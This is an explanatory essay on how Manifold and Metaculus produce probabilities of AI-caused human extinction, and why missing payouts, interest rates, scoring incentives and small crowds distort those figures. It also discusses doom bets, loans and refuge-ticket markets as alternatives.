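# Can Manifold and Metaculus forecast AI extinction?

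## How do Manifold and Metaculus produce a probability of AI extinction?

Manifold and Metaculus are websites where members of the public forecast future events. Manifold is a prediction market where users buy and sell claims on an outcome, and the price of a claim serves as a probability. Metaculus users instead enter probabilities directly, and the site combines them into one figure and scores each forecaster once the outcome is known. Both sites host questions on whether artificial intelligence (AI) will wipe out humanity and on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will appear. AGI is roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. People cite the resulting numbers as evidence about how dangerous AI is.

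The value of such estimates became a public argument in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Insiders call such a figure a "p(doom)", for probability of doom. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called it "a hunch with a percent sign", and Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, noted that Hubinger had earlier put existential risk from AI at around 80%. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reported that the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose own range is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such an estimate is making a wild guess. Manifold and Metaculus, by contrast, fix the wording and the deadline beforehand and reward people for being right. The psychologist Philip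 Tetlock's method for testing forecasters is to pin the forecast down, set a deadline and wait, but Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, found the waiting "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is human extinction. One Manifold user, Scrooge McDuck, complained in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* that extinction markets "trade more like opinion polls", and a commenter under Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets* called them "mana-weighted polls".

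### A trade on Manifold

Manifold users bet with mana (M), a play money that can't be converted to cash. Every new user gets M1,000. A YES share pays M1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a NO share does the reverse. A YES price of M0.20 therefore implies a probability of 20%. Someone who thinks the true chance is 30% expects to gain M0.10 on each YES share bought at that price, and their buying pushes the price up. According to its FAQ, Manifold relies on this profit motive to move the price towards the true probability.

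A user can buy shares on Manifold without waiting for another user to take the other side of the trade. Manifold first matches the order against limit orders, which are standing offers from other users at a stated price, and an automated market maker fills the rest. The market maker consists of a pool of YES and NO shares, initially paid for by whoever opens the question, and a formula that always gives a price. In the simplest form of the formula, the number of YES shares times the number of NO shares stays the same through every trade, and the YES price is the number of NO shares divided by the total number of shares in the pool.

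A question on whether a parliament will pass a certain bill this year might have 400 YES and 100 NO shares in its pool. The price of YES is then 100/500, or 20%, and the product of the two share counts is 40,000. A trader stakes M10 on YES. Manifold's *Market details*, an older piece of documentation, explains that each M1 creates one share of each kind, so the pool grows to 410 YES and 110 NO. To bring the product back to 40,000, the market maker gives the trader YES shares until 363.6 remain in the pool. The trader receives 46.4 shares at an average price of about 21.6%, and the quoted price rises to 23.2%. If the parliament passes the bill, the question's creator resolves it YES and the trader collects M46.4, a profit of M36.4. If the bill fails, the trader loses the M10.

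The trader can also sell before the parliament decides. If later buyers raise the price to 40%, selling all 46.4 shares into the pool brings in about M17, for a gain of M7. The sale brings in slightly less than 40% of the shares' face value because it pushes the price down. On extinction questions, selling early is the ordinary way to profit from YES, because no one would be alive to collect the final payout.

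Some markets end without an answer. An N/A resolution cancels the market: Manifold returns every trader's mana and takes back the profits of anyone who sold early, even if that leaves them with a negative balance. Creators could once choose N/A themselves. Manifold now reserves it for moderators and staff, and warns users not to open markets that count on it. (The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had opened an extinction market designed to end in N/A before its own deadline.)

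A bet on the year 2100 would lock up mana for decades, and Manifold reduces this problem by lending mana to users. They can claim an interest-free loan every day, worth 1% to 3% of their open positions. Paying members can borrow more at 0.03% a day, or about 11% a year. Manifold deducts the loan when the market resolves, limits loans on any one market to 5% of a user's equity, and excludes markets with ten traders or fewer. A user with a small position can eventually borrow back the whole stake and bet it elsewhere.

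For a time, selected questions also had a second market in "sweepcash", which winners could withdraw as real money. Manifold told its investors in March 2025 that it had closed this option because fewer people used it than the company had hoped, it confused users, and looser regulation had favoured rivals such as Kalshi. The prices below are all in mana, but play-money prices can still be informative. Manifold has reported that its forecasts fall on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. An error of that size matters little in an election forecast, but it is too large to distinguish a 1% risk of extinction from a 5% one.

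### A score on Metaculus

Metaculus users stake nothing. A forecaster enters a probability between 0.1% and 99.9% and can revise it for as long as the question stays open, and each forecast counts for as long as it stood. The basis of every score is the log score,

score = ln(p),

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A certain and correct forecast would earn 0, and everything else is negative. Since users found this confusing, Metaculus rescales it to a "Baseline score", 100 × (1 + log₂ p), under which a 50% forecast earns 0 and a perfect one would earn 100.

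Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance. Reporting 80% earns +68 if the event happens and −132 if it does not, so the forecaster expects 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132 = +28. Reporting 90% raises the reward to +85 but the penalty to −232, which lowers the expected score to +21. Reporting 70% lowers it to +24. A rule under which forecasters expect the highest score when they report what they believe is called a proper scoring rule. A cruder rule, which scores forecasters by the probability they gave to the right answer, is not proper. Under that rule, someone who believes a fair die has a one-in-six chance of showing a six would expect a higher score by reporting 5%.

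Metaculus prefers the log score to the other common proper rule, the Brier score, because the log score is more sensitive to forecasts below 10% or above 90%, where many of the consequential risks lie. The site also publishes a "Peer score", which compares a forecaster's log score with everyone else's on the same question and so, despite its name, still depends on the outcome.

People quote Metaculus' community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. On extinction questions, this median can be far below the mean. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* had a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1% from 44 forecasters, so the upper half must have averaged about 37%. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* had a similar gap in October 2024, with a median of 1% and a mean of 13.2%. The median alone doesn't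 show that a large minority of forecasters is very worried.

### The extinction questions

*Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) is the simplest of these questions and has drawn the most forecasters, about 1,800 since it was posted on Metaculus in November 2017. It covers extinction from any cause. The question resolves NO if even one human survives anywhere in the observable universe, and Metaculus counts as human anyone who is descended through live births from people alive around 2000 or could have children with them. It resolves YES if all of humanity has moved into computers as uploaded minds. In January 2025, when the question had 1,285 forecasters, the middle half of their answers ran from 0.1% to 8%. Metaculus accepts no answer below 0.1%, so about a quarter of the forecasters gave the lowest possible answer.

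Other Metaculus questions are specifically about AI. The one on a population below 5,000 counts only events that would have been extremely unlikely without AI. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) counts its five years from the arrival of AGI. The Ragnarök series has separate questions on whether the population falls by a tenth within five years, whether AI is the main cause, and how far the population falls. On Manifold, several users run near-identical markets with different deadlines. The largest recent count is in Dillard's *Manifold Creator*, a listing of one user's markets.

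| Site | Question | Figure (forecasters) | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Humans extinct before 2100, any cause | 1% (1,800) | October 2025 |
| Metaculus | AI cuts the population below 5,000 before 2100 | 2% (76) | October 2025 |
| Metaculus | Humans extinct five years after AGI | 2% (142) | October 2025 |
| Metaculus | Population falls by 10% or more within five years, by 2100 | 33% (413) | October 2025 |
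| Metaculus | If so, AI is the main cause | 40% | early 2025 |
| Metaculus | If AI causes such a fall, it reaches 95% | 50% | early 2025 |
| Metaculus | If the population drops below 400 million, extinction within 20 years | 22% (44) | October 2025 |
| Metaculus | Existential risk if AGI arrives in 2025–2030 | 50% | early 2025 |
| Manifold | AI wipes out humanity before 2030, Yudkowsky's market | 13% | early 2025 |
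| Manifold | The same, a market by the user Martin Randall | 5% | early 2025 |
| Manifold | AI wipes out humanity before 2060, 2080, 2100 or 2150 | 12–13% each | early 2025 |
| Manifold | AI wipes out humanity before 2100, Dillard's market | 14% (814) | June 2026 |

Yudkowsky's market has drifted down from 21% in September 2023. In June 2026, traders in a side market run by Metastable (another *Manifold Creator* listing) gave only a 12% chance that Yudkowsky's market would be above 21% in the third quarter.

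### Which numbers conflict

The Ragnarök answers imply about a 1.5% chance of AI extinction, close to the 1%. They give a 33% chance that a tenth of humanity dies in a catastrophe and a 40% chance that AI is the main cause if that happens, which makes 13%. Half of those AI disasters go on to kill 95% of people, which makes 6.6%, and a 22% chance of extinction after a fall of that size reduces the figure to 1.5%. The 13% and the 1% therefore differ mostly because the questions cover different outcomes. Some real disagreement may remain, because the 22% covers every cause, and an AI that set out to kill people might leave fewer survivors than a plague would. An older pair of figures is harder to reconcile. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* compared a 0.3% chance of extinction with an implied 12% chance of a 95% collapse, and both can hold only if no more than one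 collapse in 40 ends in extinction.

The forecasts about AGI are even harder to reconcile with the 1% forecast for extinction by 2100. In early 2025 Metaculus forecasters put existential risk at 50% if AGI came by 2030, 29% if it came in the 2030s, and less after that. Forecasters on both sites gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving before 2030. Together, these forecasts imply an existential risk of at least 25% from early arrival alone. Some of the gap between 25% and 1% is due to wording, since "existential" risk usually includes a permanent loss of human control that people survive. Even so, for both figures to be right, about 24 of every 25 such catastrophes would have to leave someone alive in 2100.

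Another pair of forecasts from early 2025 contradicted each other in a way that differences in wording can't explain. The forecast for extinction five years after AGI stood at 7%. Even if AGI had only a 50% chance of arriving by 2095, that implies at least a 3.5% chance of extinction before 2100. Yet the far larger crowd on the direct question gave 1% for extinction from all causes, which can't be less likely than extinction following AGI over the same period. By October 2025 the 7% had dropped to 2%, and rounding could hide any remaining conflict. The most likely explanation, given by a commenter under *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, is that different people answer each question. A few dozen forecasters with a special interest in AGI may disagree with 1,800 general users, and Metaculus doesn't require the two medians to be consistent.

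Manifold's prices can be inconsistent, even though traders could profit from correcting them. In early 2025, an AI disaster killing at least 10,000 people before 2029 was priced at 56% and one killing at least 1,000 at 55%, which is impossible because any disaster that meets the first threshold also meets the second. Fewer than 15 people had traded on either. The two markets on extinction before 2030, at 13% and 5%, concern the same event and differ mainly in how they settle. The prices for extinction by dates from 2060 to 2150 stay at 12% to 13%, which breaks no law of probability but implies almost no risk in the ninety years after 2060. The largest disagreement is between the sites. Manifold traders price extinction by AI before 2100 at 14%, while Metaculus forecasters put extinction from all causes, including AI, at 1%.

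A Manifold user called Jack built the longest chain around 2023, to show that a risk of several percent this decade was not absurd. Jack took five Metaculus forecasts of the time:

- a 50% chance of weak AGI, an AI that passes a set of listed tests, by the start of 2027;
- a 48% chance of superintelligence within three years of that;
- a 50% chance that the transition to superintelligence goes badly;
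- a 75% chance that an AI catastrophe which kills a tenth of humanity goes on to kill 95%;
- a 40% chance that extinction follows a collapse of that size.

The product is 3.6%, compared with the 1.4% that Metaculus then showed for extinction by 2100. Jack thought the true figure was higher still, because the early steps tend to happen together. A world that gets weak AGI quickly probably gets superintelligence quickly too. The link between the third and fourth steps is the weakest, because Metaculus counted a transition as good only if "widely held moral ideals" ended up guiding the future. A lasting dictatorship in which nobody died would therefore count as bad. If fewer than four in ten bad transitions involved mass death, the product would fall below 1.4%. The last forecast has also since fallen from 40% to 22%, which by itself lowers Jack's product to 2%.

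## What does the number mean if nobody can collect on extinction?

Jack multiplies the forecasts in the chain on the assumption that each is somebody's honest probability. The payout or score usually gives people a reason to be honest, but not on extinction. If it happens, a Manifold trader who bet YES and a Metaculus user who forecast 90% won't be alive to collect the mana or see the score.

### How interest can set the price on Manifold

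Suppose a trader cares about mana only while alive and plans to hold any shares until the market resolves. A YES share is worthless to this trader because it pays only if humanity is extinct, when the trader can't use the mana. A NO share pays M1 if humanity survives, but the mana spent on it can't earn anything in other markets until this one resolves.

Let y be the price of YES, so that NO costs 1 − y. Let r be the yearly return the trader can get elsewhere, T the number of years to run, and p the trader's own probability of extinction before the deadline. The NO share pays M1 with probability 1 − p. The same mana, bet elsewhere, would grow to (1 − y)(1 + r)^T, and the trader can enjoy that too only with probability 1 − p. The two uses are equally good when

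(1 − p) × 1 = (1 − p) × (1 − y)(1 + r)^T.

The factor 1 − p cancels, which leaves

y = 1 − (1 + r)^(−T).

Traders buy NO as long as the YES price is above this value. Below it, people who hold NO do better to sell and use the mana elsewhere, which pushes the YES price back up. With four years to run, a 1% annual return elsewhere gives a YES price of about 4%, and a 5% return gives about 18%. A trader who puts the chance of extinction at 1% would stop buying NO at the same price as one who puts it at 50%.

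On an ordinary question, the price still gives a rough idea of the probability, even when traders must wait years for a payout. If a candidate has a 50% chance of winning an election four years away and mana earns 5% a year elsewhere, traders buy YES below 41% and NO above 59%. The distortion can be large. Manifold traders once gave the actor Dwayne Johnson a 15% chance of winning a US presidential election. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Mantic Monday*, thought this plainly too high and blamed play money, saying people don't want to lock up their starting mana for three years to make 15%. By the formula, a 15% price on something that won't happen in three years corresponds to a 5.6% annual return elsewhere.

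The effect of interest on a market's price is hard to tell apart from a real risk of extinction. If humanity had a constant chance h of dying out each year, the probability of extinction within T years would be 1 − (1 − h)^T, which rises with T in almost the same way as the price that interest alone would produce. Martin Randall's market on extinction by AI before 2030 stood at 5% in early 2025, with about five years to run. Forecasters who honestly reported a 1% risk each year would produce that price, and so would traders who could earn 1% a year elsewhere and gave no thought to extinction.

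The derivation assumes that traders hold to the end, trust Manifold to pay the survivors, gain only mana from being right, and have enough mana to outweigh everyone else. Less obviously, it assumes that mana kept out of the market is as useless as mana staked in it to someone who dies before the deadline. With real money this would be wrong. Someone who expected the world to end in 2029 could spend the stake on travel in 2027, and would want a much better return for locking it up. With p at 50% and r at 5%, that person would stop buying NO once the YES price fell to 59%, instead of 18%, and the price would again depend on the probability of doom. Mana buys little except other bets, so p comes closer to cancelling out on Manifold than it would on a cash market.

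Jack, who ran a Manifold market on extinction before 2030, pointed out that YES bettors could still collect if everyone had become a computer upload. The payout problem also affects questions about disasters that could leave survivors. A comment on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, apparently by Yudkowsky, argued that in most such cases AI kills everyone, so YES pays only in the unlikely case that it kills half a billion people "without disrupting Manifold settlement". A trader who reasons this way can expect AI to kill everyone and still think a price of 5% is too high.

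Interest alone doesn't explain the prices, which were flat at 12% to 13% in early 2025. At 1% a year, it would have put a market on extinction before 2060 at 29% and one on extinction before 2150 at 71%. No single rate of return fits both the actual prices and Randall's 5%. Profit doesn't explain who is on the NO side either. Anyone who bought NO at 86% in Dillard's market on 2100 in June 2026 and held it would earn about 0.2% a year for 73 years.

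### What a survivors-only score rewards

On Metaculus, the missing payout pushes in one direction only. A forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports q normally expects a log score of

p ln(q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

which is highest at q = p. If nobody is left to receive a score after extinction, the first term disappears and the forecaster expects

(1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The forecaster's expected score falls as the reported probability q rises, whatever their true belief p, as long as p is below 1. The best report is therefore zero, or 0.1% on Metaculus, which is the minimum it allows. The Peer score doesn't remove this incentive, because it subtracts other users' scores, which the forecaster can't change.

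The temptation to understate the risk grows with the forecaster's worry. If humanity survives, a forecast of 0.1% earns a Baseline score of 99.9. Someone who believes the risk is 1% and says so earns 98.6, which is almost as much. An honest forecast of 10% earns 15 points less than the 0.1% forecast, and an honest forecast of 50% earns zero.

Some Metaculus users have noticed that nobody can collect on extinction. One commenter recommended forecasting the lowest possible probability as the "optimal strategy" and added that the comment was only half a joke. In 2020 one of the site's most active forecasters said there had been several such jokes and hoped they were only jokes. Another very active forecaster thought some people were serious and cared more about feeling clever for gaming the system than about misleading anyone. On questions that resolve in 2100, though, a forecaster is unlikely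 to benefit from the strategy. One critic multiplied a 6% chance that Metaculus still exists in 2100 by a 1% chance that the user is alive and a 15% chance that the user still cares, and got roughly one in 10,000. Even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh so small a chance of benefiting. The critic conceded that the strategy makes more sense on questions with nearer deadlines.

Metaculus has replied that where extinction biases the incentives, it encourages forecasters to predict their true beliefs, but no score backs up this request. Extinction questions also fit poorly with Metaculus' *FAQ*, which requires a yes-or-no question to have a clear way to resolve both Yes and No. Metaculus gives the example of a question on whether users of any prediction market would lose $1 million. Administrators could have confirmed a loss from news reports but had no practical way to confirm that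 none had occurred. Experienced users could therefore expect the question to resolve Yes or not at all, and would learn to forecast too high on similar questions. An extinction question has the opposite fault, since it can only resolve No or not at all.

Most forecasters evidently don't follow the incentive, or the median on jzima's question would be 0.1% instead of 1%. About a quarter of them were at the minimum in January 2025, and some of those no doubt believe extinction is that unlikely. If all of them were gaming the score and privately held high estimates, moving them from the bottom of the ranking to the top would raise the median to 8%, which was then the upper quartile. Gaming by entering the minimum could therefore hide a median of 8%, but not one of 30%. This calculation doesn't account for anyone who lowered their forecast without going to the minimum, such as someone who believed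 20% and entered 5%. One Metaculus user has argued that bad incentives cause visible trouble only on questions with fewer than about ten forecasters, because the users' habit of predicting honestly is stronger than the incentives.

Laziness may distort the figure as much as gaming does. Until late 2023 Metaculus ranked people by a points system under which some questions awarded points even for the worst possible forecast. Alexander explained in an earlier *Mantic Monday* that the best way to earn points without effort was to copy the community prediction. Copying leaves the number unchanged but makes it look as though many people reached it independently. jzima's question opened in 2017, under that system, so its 1,800 forecasters may represent far fewer than 1,800 separate judgements. Even careful forecasters can't learn from their mistakes on a question that takes decades to resolve. *Improving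 Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with existential risk partly for this reason.

### Selling before the end

Unlike Metaculus users, Manifold traders can collect before a question resolves by selling their shares. Alexander gives the example of a hundred-year bet on global warming. A trader buys YES at 50 cents. Temperatures rise for ten years as the trader predicted, others come to agree, and the trader sells at 80 cents.

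This works, as Alexander noted, only if evidence arrives gradually. Most of the evidence about the presidential election of 2100, for instance, won't appear until 2099. AI could do growing damage for years before a final catastrophe, in which case people who bought YES early could sell to those who became worried later. But the catastrophe could also be the first clear sign of danger, and then no holder of YES would be able to sell in time.

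Resale also needs a buyer, who must in turn find someone to pay more, and so on until the deadline. The last holder gains nothing either way, because the shares pay out only if humanity is extinct. If all traders cared only about mana and knew this about each other, nobody would want to be the last buyer, and by the same reasoning nobody would buy earlier either. YES keeps a resale value because some people buy it for other reasons, such as putting a belief on record. A trader seeking profit has to predict how worried those people will be next year. Their worry may rise with the danger, but a YES holder can also profit by selling during a false alarm, and would gain nothing from a catastrophe that came without warning.

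### Yudkowsky's early-closing market

Yudkowsky's market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030 relies entirely on such price movements. It was still open in June 2026 and is due to resolve N/A around the start of 2027, three years before anyone could know the answer. An N/A resolution on Manifold takes back any profits that early sellers made. The market's description suggests otherwise, because it says that profits and losses will be "reflected in your current wealth".

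A trader who buys 100 YES shares for M13 and sells them for M26 therefore gets only temporary use of the extra M13. If the trader earns 5% on it elsewhere for a year, the lasting gain is M0.65. That gain shrinks as the closing date approaches, because the trader has less time to invest the M13.

The N/A ending also removes the reason to buy NO and wait, since a NO holder only gets the stake back. The interest formula therefore doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's market. The payout problem may not explain the whole gap between its 13% and the 5% on Randall's ordinary market, because the two markets probably had different traders. Yudkowsky is famous for expecting AI to kill everyone, and people who agree are more likely to come across his market than Randall's. They may be better informed about AI or merely more alarmed. In a market with few active traders, a handful of people who share his view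 can keep the price several points higher.

On an ordinary question, traders would close such a gap by buying YES for M0.05 in one market and NO for M0.87 in the other, which guarantees M1 for M0.92. Here that trade loses M0.05 if humanity survives, because Yudkowsky's market refunds the M0.87 and Randall's pays nothing on YES. Arbitrage therefore doesn't bring the prices together, and no final answer in 2027 will show which was closer to the truth. A fair comparison would randomly assign traders from one pool to the two kinds of market, which nobody appears to have tried.

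A trader on Manifold's *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060, what will have contributed* defended another Yudkowsky market that won't resolve. The trader argued that its price still moves, so people gain or lose as events unfold. That is true of any asset that can be resold, but its price can stay wrong for as long as enough people share the mistake.

### Opinion poll or forecast?

Jack thought that the incentives that normally make markets accurate "turn into a negative" on existential risk. Jack's market on extinction from any cause had a lower price than Randall's market on extinction by AI alone. Jack attributed this partly to people's common error of judging a specific story more likely than the general event that includes it.

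The comparison with opinion polls fits some markets exactly. The commenter under Kendiukhov's list gave the example of a market on how AI would kill everyone, where no answer can ever pay out. Someone who buys YES on extinction and never sells has spent mana on a vote, and people with more mana can buy more votes. Scrooge McDuck added that NO is unattractive too, because mana earns more elsewhere, so people who think a price is too high have little reason to correct it. This explains the flat 12% to 13% on deadlines from 2060 to 2150 better than interest does. The poll's sample is odd because it consists of people who chose to bet on AI doom, although the weighting favours those who have earned mana by being right about other things.

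People can forecast honestly without a payout. Metaculus runs some series of questions with no prizes or medals, and users answer them out of curiosity or for the sake of their reputation. The creator of Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign* suggested that people have a stronger motive, because accurate information might help avert the destruction of everything anyone values. But the same motive can lead people to exaggerate. A trader who wants governments to act may buy YES well above the price they believe in, and a trader who fears panic may do the reverse.

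Alexander suggested looking at what people with good records on short-term questions predict on long-term ones. Metaculus did something similar until November 2024, with a second forecast that weighted users by past performance. On questions that resolved in 2021, the weighted forecast had a Brier score of 0.107 and the ordinary community prediction 0.108, where lower is better. If weighting by track record adds so little on questions with known answers, it probably can't make forecasts reliable on questions without them. Metaculus' 1% is best read as the opinion of a crowd that forecasts other things well, but whose most worried members are under some pressure to lower their forecasts. Manifold's 14% is the opinion of a smaller and more self-selected crowd.

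### Changes in the forecast

A constant bias cancels out when one compares the same forecast at two dates. Between June 2022 and September 2023, Metaculus' weighted forecast that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of humanity by 2100 rose from 1.6% to 3.4%. The matching forecasts for engineered pathogens and nuclear war stayed at 0.07% and 0.06%. Missing scores affect all three questions, so they can't easily explain why only the AI forecast rose. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 during that period is a much better explanation. The rise is good evidence that forecasters became more worried about AI, whatever the true level of risk.

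Slow declines on Manifold are harder to interpret, because a market's probability can fall without any news. If traders can earn 5% a year elsewhere, the interest formula gives 18% with four years left, 14% with three, 9% with two and 5% with one. A real risk of extinction by a fixed date also shrinks as years pass without it. A constant yearly risk would have taken Yudkowsky's market from 21% in September 2023 to about 17% in early 2025. The market fell four points further, which could reflect good news or a change of traders.

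The interest rate and the time remaining change little over a few days, so a sudden jump after an AI accident or a new treaty shows that traders have changed their minds or expect others to. But a small crowd can change its forecast for poor reasons. The active forecaster who reported the jokes in 2020 believed that a single, not very insightful comment had moved a Metaculus estimate by about 10%. If the forecast moves on both sites at once, on questions with hundreds of participants, one persuasive comment or one rich trader is much less likely to be the cause.

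## Can a better bet or scoring rule get round the problem?

People who expect extinction can profit from being right if someone pays them in advance. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who finds the fear of hostile AI fanciful, sent Yudkowsky $100. Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI has ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface on that date. If Yudkowsky wins, he owes nothing and will have had up to thirteen years to spend the $100.

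### Paying first

Let p be the chance that AI ends the world in time and r the yearly return on money after inflation. The two sides of the bet are equally good when

100(1 + r)^13 = 200(1 − p).

If money earns no return, the break-even value of p is 50%. At a return of 2% a year, it is about 35%. At 5.5%, it is zero, because $100 would double by 2030 without the bet. For this reason, Caplan called the deal "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%".

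The bet shows at most whether each man puts the chance of doom above or below the break-even point of 35%, since that determines which side is worth taking. Even that is uncertain, because Yudkowsky had another motive. He required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets to save the world. A more precise estimate would need a market in which many people bid on the repayment. If bids settled at $140 instead of $200, the implied chance of doom at 2% interest would be about 8%.

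Such a market would also have to deal with people who don't pay. In 2024 a donor called Vasco gave €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, in a bet with its supporter Greg Colbourn. Colbourn owes €20,000 plus inflation if he or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027. According to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, Vasco calculated that the deal was worthwhile if at least 60% of the money came back, and he expected 90%. A lender who expects to lose 10% to default will ask for the same repayment as one who sees a 10% chance of extinction, so we can't tell from the price which risk the lender had in mind.

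Security would reduce the risk of default, but it can also remove the point of the bet. If Colbourn had to set aside €20,000 in cash to guarantee the repayment, he would have less to spend before the end than if he had never bet. A house would be better security, since its owner can keep living in it, but Colbourn had been told that such a contract probably couldn't be enforced. He said his main motive was to show publicly how serious he was. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second bet he has since accepted, in which Caplan pays him $250 up front and he repays $500 plus inflation in 2030. Caplan earns at least 19% a year if humanity survives and Colbourn pays.

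### Loans and interest rates

An ordinary loan amounts to the same bet, because the borrower never repays it if humanity goes extinct first. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the 2024 bet, estimated that Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000 and repaid about €15,000 four years later. Caplan argues that people who took doom seriously would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met anyone who claimed to be doing this.

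The economist Tyler Cowen makes a similar challenge in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), but asks worried people to buy put options, which pay out if share prices crash. He suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on them. The writer Tom Chivers had objected that betting against shares would probably lose money, because AI is likely to boost the economy enormously, and that winning would be pointless if AI killed everyone. Cowen replied that most disasters would frighten investors well before everyone died. Like selling YES early on Manifold, buying puts works only if the catastrophe is gradual.

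Borrowing is harder than Caplan suggests. Colbourn said that banks had refused him a mortgage because his income was small and irregular, and that the only loans he could get were at about 10% a year, secured against his cryptocurrency. A heavy borrower is also ruined if the world survives, which someone who puts the chance of doom at 20% considers 80% likely. *You can't really bet on doom* points out that someone who bets on collapse by 2030 loses the bet if it arrives in 2032, and still dies. A commenter on the article argued that even with a 95% chance of the end, a sensible person plans for the other 5%, when retirement savings would be useful.

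Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied the same reasoning to whole economies in January 2023. If savers expected to die soon, they would have less reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer them higher interest. Savers who expected AI to make them rich would also save less. The standard formula is

r = ρ + σg,

where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is how heavily people discount the future (including their chance of dying), g is economic growth and σ is how strongly they prefer steady spending to a sudden rise. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% raises the interest rate from 3% to 31%. Yet the 30-year US rate after inflation ended 2022 at 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong, in which case worried people could borrow cheaply.

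The argument is stronger against a high risk of extinction than against a moderate one. A constant yearly risk adds roughly its own size to ρ. A 50% chance of extinction over 30 years would raise the interest rate by about 2.3 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of 1.6%. A 10% chance would raise it by only 0.35 points. The 30-year rate had been below zero as recently as March 2022, so ordinary movements within a single year were several times larger.

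It is also unclear who would push the rate up. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* replied that a bet on the early arrival of AI ties up investors' money until it is worthless to them, because they are either dead or too rich to care. It makes more sense for investors who expect AI early to spend more, but no individual can spend enough to move the rate. A bond trader could profit earlier, but only if other traders came to expect extinction while there was still time to enjoy the winnings. A commenter under Chow and colleagues' *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* added that no analyst is paid to find out whether the chance of doom is 1% or 10%.

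The evidence on whether people act on such expectations is mixed. Chow and colleagues cite research in which people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment that lengthened lives led people to save more. *You can't really bet on doom*, however, cites research that found people with a fatal diagnosis hardly change their spending, apart from medical costs. Chow and colleagues found almost no direct evidence on how interest rates respond to the risk of human extinction.

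### Tickets to a shelter

The economist Robin Hanson proposed trading something that keeps its value almost until extinction. *Refuge Markets*, his post on Overcoming Bias, imagines a shelter in a disused mine, stocked with years of food and always occupied. A ticket gives its holder a place there for a set period, and people can trade tickets years ahead. If the danger grows, the price rises, and a trader can sell at a profit while everyone is still alive.

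The price would also depend on interest rates and on how rich people were. Overcoming Bias' *Compare Refuge, Resort* therefore pairs each shelter with a resort that offers the same simple lifestyle and little protection. Traders exchange tickets for one against tickets for the other. Suppose a stay in either is worth v in normal times, a shelter place is worth V in a disaster, and the chance of disaster during the stay is d. If the resort is useless in a disaster, a shelter ticket should cost

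1 + dV / ((1 − d)v)

resort tickets. Both tickets are for the same dates, so the interest rate cancels. If a place that saves someone's life is worth 1,000 times an ordinary stay, a 0.1% risk gives a price of two resort tickets and a 0.2% risk gives a price of three. Nobody knows the true ratio of V to v, so the price alone doesn't reveal d, but an increase from two to three would still be informative. Hanson would also sell tickets valid only if a government adopted a certain policy. A lower exchange rate with the policy than without it would suggest that traders expected the policy to make disaster less likely.

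Readers of Hanson's blog doubted that guards would turn away their own families to admit ticket holders. Hanson answered that the market needs only a substantial chance that guards will honour the tickets. Comparisons between policies would be misleading only if a policy changed that chance. The tickets have a worse problem when the risk is AI. As Fox points out in *Bets on an Extreme Future*, they cover only futures in which shelters help and people have time to reach them. An AI that set out to kill everyone could presumably find people sheltering in a mine. Someone who feared only that kind of disaster would pay no more for a ticket to the shelter than for one to the resort.

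Stuart Armstrong objected in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* that traders would lose money for only one kind of mistake before a disaster. Those who overestimate the risk keep buying tickets that they never need and gradually run out of money, while those who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens. Over decades of survival, the optimists would end up with most of the money, and their views would set the price even if the risk had been real. Armstrong preferred markets on near misses, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, or a conventional war between nuclear powers. These happen often enough to correct both optimists and pessimists, but somebody still has to judge how many near misses correspond to one catastrophe.

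### Smaller disasters

Manifold user Scrooge McDuck tried something similar, using a series of markets on AI disasters with different death tolls. Plagues and wars roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths divides the probability by about the same factor. If AI disasters did too, traders could estimate the probability of extinction from the prices for smaller disasters, which would leave plenty of survivors to collect their winnings.

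The estimate is very sensitive to the prices. If the market gives a 55% chance of at least 1,000 deaths and a 45% chance of at least 10,000, the power law implies about a 14% chance of 8 billion deaths. If the second price is 35%, the implied chance drops to 2.4%. The actual prices were 55% and 56%, which is impossible because the higher death toll can't be more likely than the lower one. The market had so few traders that nobody had corrected even this error, let alone an error of a few points in the gap between the prices.

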